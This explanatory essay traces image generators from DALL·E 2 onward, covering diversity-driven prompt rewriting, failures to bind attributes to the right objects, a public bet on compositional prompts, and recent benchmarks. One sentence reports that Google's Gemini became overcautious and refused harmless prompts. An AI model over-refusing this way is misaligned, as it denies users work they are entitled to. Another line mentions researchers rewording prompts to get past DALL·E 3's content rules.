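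DALL·E drew a blond woman leading a meeting when the prompt requested one, but for "a disabled woman leading a meeting" it drew a visibly disabled person attending a meeting that someone else led. The first prompt serves as a control because it shows that the system could draw a woman in charge. A single pair of prompts cannot show how often this happened.

OpenAI had announced its safeguards by the time of this research, but Bianchi and colleagues referred to filters and balancing during training, and did not establish whether the system was adding words to their prompts. This may not matter much for these examples, because the July technique addressed missing information about race and gender. Adding "female" or "Asian" to a prompt does not make the system show a house in good repair or a disabled woman at the head of the table.

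### Prompt rewriting after DALL·E 2

OpenAI rewrote prompts openly with DALL·E 3. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explained that ChatGPT turned each request into a more detailed prompt and could add race and gender when the user hadn't described the people in it. In early trials, the people in the generated images had been mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions to ask for more variety.

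OpenAI later loosened the broad training-data filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for the worst material, partly because the old filters had removed too many pictures of women. The 2022 post had already suggested that better filters might reduce bias.

The system card acknowledged that rewriting a prompt can change its meaning, introduce new biases and go against what the user wants, all objections that users could have raised in 2022. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none, or gave human features to non-human things. OpenAI also found that a second round of rewriting by another language model brought prompts closer to its guidelines, raising its internal score from 64.0 to as much as 77.1. The company launched without the second round, citing speed, performance and user experience.

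Google ran into the opposite problem in February 2024, when it paused the generation of pictures of people in its Gemini app three weeks after launching the feature. Raghavan (2024) wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as those set in a particular historical context. Gemini had also become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan did not say whether the tuning involved adding hidden words to prompts.

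Judging by OpenAI's description, DALL·E 2's technique had a similar weakness. It applied when the prompt did not specify race or gender, but a prompt can determine both without naming either, as a request for a medieval pope does. Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, concluded that attempts to correct image generators had backfired, with too little diversity in some pictures and misplaced diversity in others. They left open whether editing prompts could ever be enough without better training data. OpenAI seems to have noticed Google's trouble. Willison pointed out that the system card for GPT-4o's image generator has a section on "Ahistorical and Unrealistic Bias".

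Any such correction also needs a target, and the right one is not obvious. OpenAI's 2022 announcement referred to the world's population, while Luccioni and colleagues used the American workforce. Ferreira (2025), in *Using complex prompts to identify fine-grained biases in image generation through ChatGPT-4o*, argued that a generic scene has no correct mix of people. A technology conference in Nairobi will look different from one in Silicon Valley, and the prompt may not include the location.

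Ferreira also tested whether OpenAI's diversity measures worked on long prompts. He had ChatGPT-4o write 80 short stories about pastors, rappers, judges and poets without mentioning anyone's demographics, then illustrate them with DALL·E 3. He classified the pictures himself. All 20 pastors and all 20 judges were white men, as were most of the poets. Women and people who were not white appeared more often in the background. The extra detail seemed to bypass the diversity measures, perhaps because the system treated a long prompt as already complete. Ferreira had expected the detail to bring out differences between the stories.

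## Where DALL·E 2 failed to combine objects and attributes

When given longer descriptions, DALL·E 2 often drew everything the user had requested but gave the colours, clothes or positions to the wrong things. It lacked what researchers call attribute binding, the ability to assign each property in a prompt to the right object.

### What an early tester found

Swimmer963, a user of the discussion forum LessWrong, wrote one of the most detailed early accounts, *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do* (2022). It is based on several days of tests, probably dozens of hours in all.

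DALL·E 2 handled lists of objects well. When a prompt only listed eight objects, including a computer, a ceiling fan and a rug, the pictures consistently contained at least seven of them in a sensible arrangement. DALL·E 2 also added a room with walls and a floor. It could also draw one character with several specified traits.

DALL·E 2 had much more trouble drawing two characters than one. In a scene for a piece of fan fiction, it mixed up the characters' ages, genders and hair colours. It also blended Captain America with Iron Man, although it could draw either alone. Swimmer963 guessed that the model had "two characters" and, separately, "a list of traits", which it assigned mostly at random.

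This would explain why pairs that differed in exactly one trait came out right. If the prompt describes one person with red hair and one with blue, either way of assigning the colours gives a correct picture. If the two differ in n traits, only 2 of the 2ⁿ possible assignments are correct, so the chance of success is 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. That is 1 in 2 for two traits and 1 in 8 for four. (The real model was probably less random than this, since some traits usually go together.)

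DALL·E 2 also applied attributes to things the prompt had not connected them with. A prompt for a girl with pink hair was likely to produce pink walls or pink clothes as well, and several images of Rapunzel showed her in a gown apparently made of hair. When Swimmer963 selected the computer in a finished picture and tried to make it levitate, DALL·E 2 produced a levitating fan and a levitating box.

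Other failures look more like a tendency to draw familiar pictures. Asked for a dress made of Kermit the Frog toys, DALL·E 2 repeatedly drew a Kermit toy wearing a dress. In half an hour of attempts at two dogs in Roman uniform looking at New York through a spyglass from a pirate ship, it drew either the ship and the city or the dogs with their uniforms and spyglasses. It spelled very poorly, though it could reliably write "STOP" on a stop sign.

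Swimmer963 chose the prompts and mostly gave no success rates. OpenAI's ban on sharing realistic faces also kept some pictures out of the post. These tests were good for finding kinds of failure, but they can't show how common each kind was.

### Why colours changed places

OpenAI's researchers already knew about the problem. Ramesh and colleagues illustrated it with the prompt "a red cube on top of a blue cube", which unCLIP handled worse than GLIDE did. They suspected that the CLIP embedding does not explicitly record which attribute belongs to which object. If an embedding records only that there is a red cube and a blue cube, with one on top of the other, it fits a picture of a blue cube on top of a red cube equally well.

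To examine why DALL·E 2 failed to combine objects and attributes, OpenAI's researchers encoded existing pictures with CLIP and decoded the results. In two of their three examples, the decoder mixed up the colours of two objects. In the third, it did not reliably reproduce the objects' relative sizes. This procedure does not use the prior, so a better prior alone would not have fixed the problem. The decoder's separate text input did little to help.

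CLIP's training gives it little reason to learn such distinctions. For each picture, the training error is

error = −log( exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(s_N)) )

where s₁ is the picture's matching score with its own caption, s₂ to s_N are its scores with the other captions in the batch, and N is the size of the batch. Suppose CLIP ignored word order and gave "a red cube on a blue cube" and "a blue cube on a red cube" the same score. If both captions were in the batch, the fraction could not exceed one half, and the error could not fall below log 2, or about 0.69. Training would then push CLIP to tell them apart. But even among 32,768 captions from the internet, such a pair will hardly ever turn up. The other captions describe dogs, kitchens and football matches, and the words "red", "blue" and "cube" are enough to rule them out.

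The pseudonymous writer Gwern made this argument in *Scaling Image Generation Will Work*. Gwern added that a fixed-size embedding is bound to struggle as a prompt gets more detailed, because it uses the same number of values to represent a scene with ten objects as a scene with one.

A test of CLIP itself supports the same conclusion. *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2* (Marcus, Davis and Aaronson, 2022) cited Winoground, a benchmark in which models match pictures with captions that contain the same words in different orders. CLIP did not do significantly better than chance.

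Spelling probably suffered for a related reason. Ramesh and colleagues thought the embedding might not record exactly how the words in a picture are spelled. The system also receives a caption as tokens, numbered chunks of text that are often whole words, rather than as individual letters. It has to learn what each token looks like from training pictures that show it written out. This fits the success with "STOP" and may also explain why common words such as "black" and "woman" were legible on the signs that exposed OpenAI's additions to prompts.

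### Testing it systematically

Marcus and colleagues gave DALL·E 2 fourteen deliberately difficult prompts and looked at ten pictures for each. Five prompts produced at least one entirely correct picture, but no prompt produced ten. They noted that the appropriate standard depends on the use, since an illustrator can pick the best of ten pictures but a safety-critical application needs much greater reliability.

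One prompt described a donkey and an octopus holding opposite ends of a rope while a cat jumped over it. Every picture contained a donkey, a cat, a rope and some many-legged creature, but none got more than one of the relations right. DALL·E 2 also had trouble with negation. When the researchers requested an oil painting of a couple caught in the rain with no umbrellas, half of the pictures included an umbrella. But the system correctly left the leaves off a maple tree in January, which the researchers had expected to be difficult.

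The researchers chose the prompts to expose weaknesses and judged the results themselves, so the figure of five out of fourteen does not estimate how well DALL·E 2 did in ordinary use.

Conwell and Ullman (2022), in *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, ran a more careful experiment using 15 basic relations from research on human perception and language. Eight were physical, such as "in", "on" and "under", and seven involved an agent, such as "pushing" and "helping". They made five prompts for each relation by drawing at random, with some restrictions, from twelve objects and agents. They kept the first 18 pictures for each of the 75 prompts, 1,350 in all. They recruited 169 people online, each of whom saw ten prompts and selected every picture that matched.

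On average, raters accepted 22.2% of the pictures, with a 95% confidence interval of 18.3% to 26.6%. They accepted 16.9% for physical relations and 28.4% for relations involving an agent. No relation scored significantly above 50%. Conwell and Ullman suspected that raters were generous with relations like "helping", since almost any picture of two robots touching could count.

"Touching" had the highest average, 42%, but the rate varied widely between prompts. Raters accepted 87% of the pictures for a child touching a bowl and 11% for a monkey touching an iguana. In a separate example, DALL·E 2 could easily draw a spoon in a cup but not a cup on a spoon. If the system had learned a general rule for "on" or "touching", the objects should have mattered much less. Conwell and Ullman concluded that many of the successes came from familiar combinations in the training data.

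The study is good evidence that DALL·E 2 handled simple relations badly when the combination of objects was arbitrary. Most users request less unusual combinations than a box on a knife, so their success rate was probably higher. The study tested only DALL·E 2's pictures, so it is unclear how close to 100% a perfect set would have scored. The study also does not establish the cause, because either a faulty embedding or a deeper inability to combine concepts could produce these results.

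### An engineering fault or a deeper one

Gwern blamed the failures on engineering, arguing that CLIP gave the decoder wrong information about the image, which no later step could correct. In this account, CLIP's text encoder also handled language poorly because it was small and had been trained on short captions instead of starting as a language model. Gwern attributed the trouble with anime and realistic faces to OpenAI's choices. The first DALL·E had produced some legible text on storefronts, so such models were not inherently incapable of rendering text. Gwern expected known methods and larger models to solve all of these problems, and suggested letting users bypass unCLIP and use GLIDE directly in the meantime.

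That last suggestion might have achieved less than Gwern hoped. The evidence that GLIDE was better at binding came from one prompt. In OpenAI's broader comparison, GLIDE was only slightly better at matching captions, but those captions may not have tested binding much.

Conwell and Ullman saw a larger gap in DALL·E 2's compositionality, which in their sense requires both the parts of a scene and the rules that connect them. They noted that perhaps the only explicit record of word order in DALL·E 2 was the position information in CLIP's text encoder, which the rest of the network could easily outweigh. They suggested changes to the architecture. Marcus and colleagues likewise questioned whether DALL·E 2 was progress towards general-purpose AI.

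Google announced Imagen in May 2022 and Parti in June. Imagen relied less on CLIP and used a much larger text encoder, and Google reported better results on composition, counting and text. In comments under Swimmer963's post, Gwern took this as strong support for his view, since neither system seemed to need a new idea aimed at these faults. But few people outside Google could try either model.

### Scott Alexander's bet

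Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, also expected a better language model to solve most of the problem. A reader called Vitor thought that truly solving it would take something close to human-level AI. In June 2022 they bet $100 on five prompts:

- a stained-glass woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder holding a key in its mouth
- a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
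- a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail
- an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick
- a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball

Alexander would win if, by 1 June 2025, a model got three of them right in every detail, with ten attempts at each.

Alexander declared victory in September 2022 in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He counted three prompts passed by Imagen, two by Parti, and none by DALL·E 2 or Stable Diffusion. Imagen did not generate people, so he had replaced the people in the prompts with robots. Readers objected that details were still wrong, and professional raters from the data-labelling company Surge accepted only the cat image. Alexander withdrew the claim and later gave a full account of the bet in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025).

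| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL·E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 of 5, revised to 1 | Alexander, then Surge's raters |
| January 2024 | DALL·E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge's raters |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander |

The scores depended a good deal on who judged the pictures. The LessWrong post *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* counted four passes for Imagen 3, while Alexander counted three, probably from the same pictures. GPT-4o's result was clearer, since every prompt worked on the first try. Gwern, whom the two bettors had named as judge, agreed that Alexander had won.

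Marcus had stayed out of the bet. After the 2022 claim, he argued in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?* that supposed solutions to compositionality had always failed under careful inspection. In 2025, he accepted in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* that Alexander had won but denied that AI had mastered composition. The five prompts had been public for three years, so they or close variants could have entered the training data. He also gave GPT-4o a new prompt with five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times in a row. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

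Training on the published prompts is unlikely to explain all of the progress. Marcus himself found GPT-4o "markedly better than DALL-E 2", and it passed one of his tests, which was to draw a scientist in a nightclub balancing a red basketball on a blue frisbee. But Alexander found that GPT-4o failed on a longer prompt combining the fox, the basketball, the raven and a newspaper headline. He compared this to a person trying to hold too many instructions in working memory, and thought that models able to plan and check their work would overcome it.

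Alexander and Marcus disagree partly about what would count as success. Alexander treats understanding as a matter of degree, with models learning ever deeper patterns. Marcus thinks a model that has mastered composition should not fail on new prompts that a teenager could check. The bet showed that progress came quickly, as Alexander had expected, but five prompts cannot prove that a model will handle every combination.

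### Which failures remain

Image generators have since improved most at spelling. Gwern noted in 2026 that several could produce large amounts of accurate text, and that people had largely forgotten how severe the problems were in 2022.

Simple attribute binding has also improved a great deal. On GenEval, an automated test with short prompts and at most four objects to count, *Nucleus-Image* (2026) reported overall scores of 0.87 for two leading open models, where 1 is perfect. Their attribute binding scores were lower, at 0.71 and 0.77. Grading errors may explain part of that gap. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 pictures that GenEval's grader had failed and judged 190 of them correct.

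Performance on relations has improved more unevenly. In *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025) repeated Conwell and Ullman's experiment with DALL·E 3. They reworded 25 of the 75 prompts, mostly to get past its content rules. They also turned off DALL·E 3's prompt rewriting, so they tested the image model alone. DALL·E 3 beat DALL·E 2 on every relation. For "in", "on" and "near", average agreement rose from below 40% to above 80%.

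DALL·E 3 did significantly worse when the researchers reversed the roles, as in "a rabbit chasing a tiger", and most combinations of two relations scored low. Fu and colleagues suggested that unusual scenes were rarer in the training data. Their evidence is thin, because the correlation between a prompt's plausibility and its score was only 0.09.

Counting remains a weakness even in the best models. *NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) requested between 1 and 100 objects from nine systems and scored how close each came to the right number. The best commercial system scored below 0.75 out of 1 for up to 25 objects, and none exceeded 0.16 for 76 to 100. Human raters disagreed about the most crowded pictures, and OpenAI's pictures came from DALL·E 3 in early 2025, so the results for large numbers are only a rough guide to current models. But *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models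 on Image-Description Prompts* (2026) also found that miscounting was among the typical errors of the two leading models it tested, while weaker models left things out and garbled text.

The missing-umbrella problem has also persisted. *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* reported in November 2026 that image generators often still draw what the prompt tells them to leave out.

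In *GenOlympiad*, Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) used 801 very hard prompts to look for the limits of current systems. One prompt requires 23 dice whose faces add up to 131. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which a system met every hard requirement, overall and in four of the nine categories.

| Category | Nano Banana Pro (Google) | GPT-Image-2.5 (OpenAI) | GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra, drawing with code |
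|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 41.5 | 30.4 | 62.2 | 65.4 |
| Scenes contrary to common sense | 27.8 | 23.0 | 33.0 | 38.4 |
| Quantity and precision | 17.1 | 13.2 | 24.3 | 40.8 |
| Spatial and 3D reasoning | 11.2 | 18.4 | 12.5 | 26.7 |
| Overall | 23.9 | 14.9 | 33.0 | 40.5 |

These tasks are much harder than putting a red cube on a blue one, so the low scores do not mean the failures of 2022 have returned. The last two columns are relevant to the old dispute. Having a language model rewrite the prompts more than doubled GPT-Image-2.5's overall score, much as Gwern and Alexander would have expected, but it did not help with spatial reasoning. GPT-6 Astra did best by writing a program that draws the picture, although the results were less attractive. Such a program has to specify each shape's colour and position, so it keeps the kind of information that CLIP's embedding seems to have lost.
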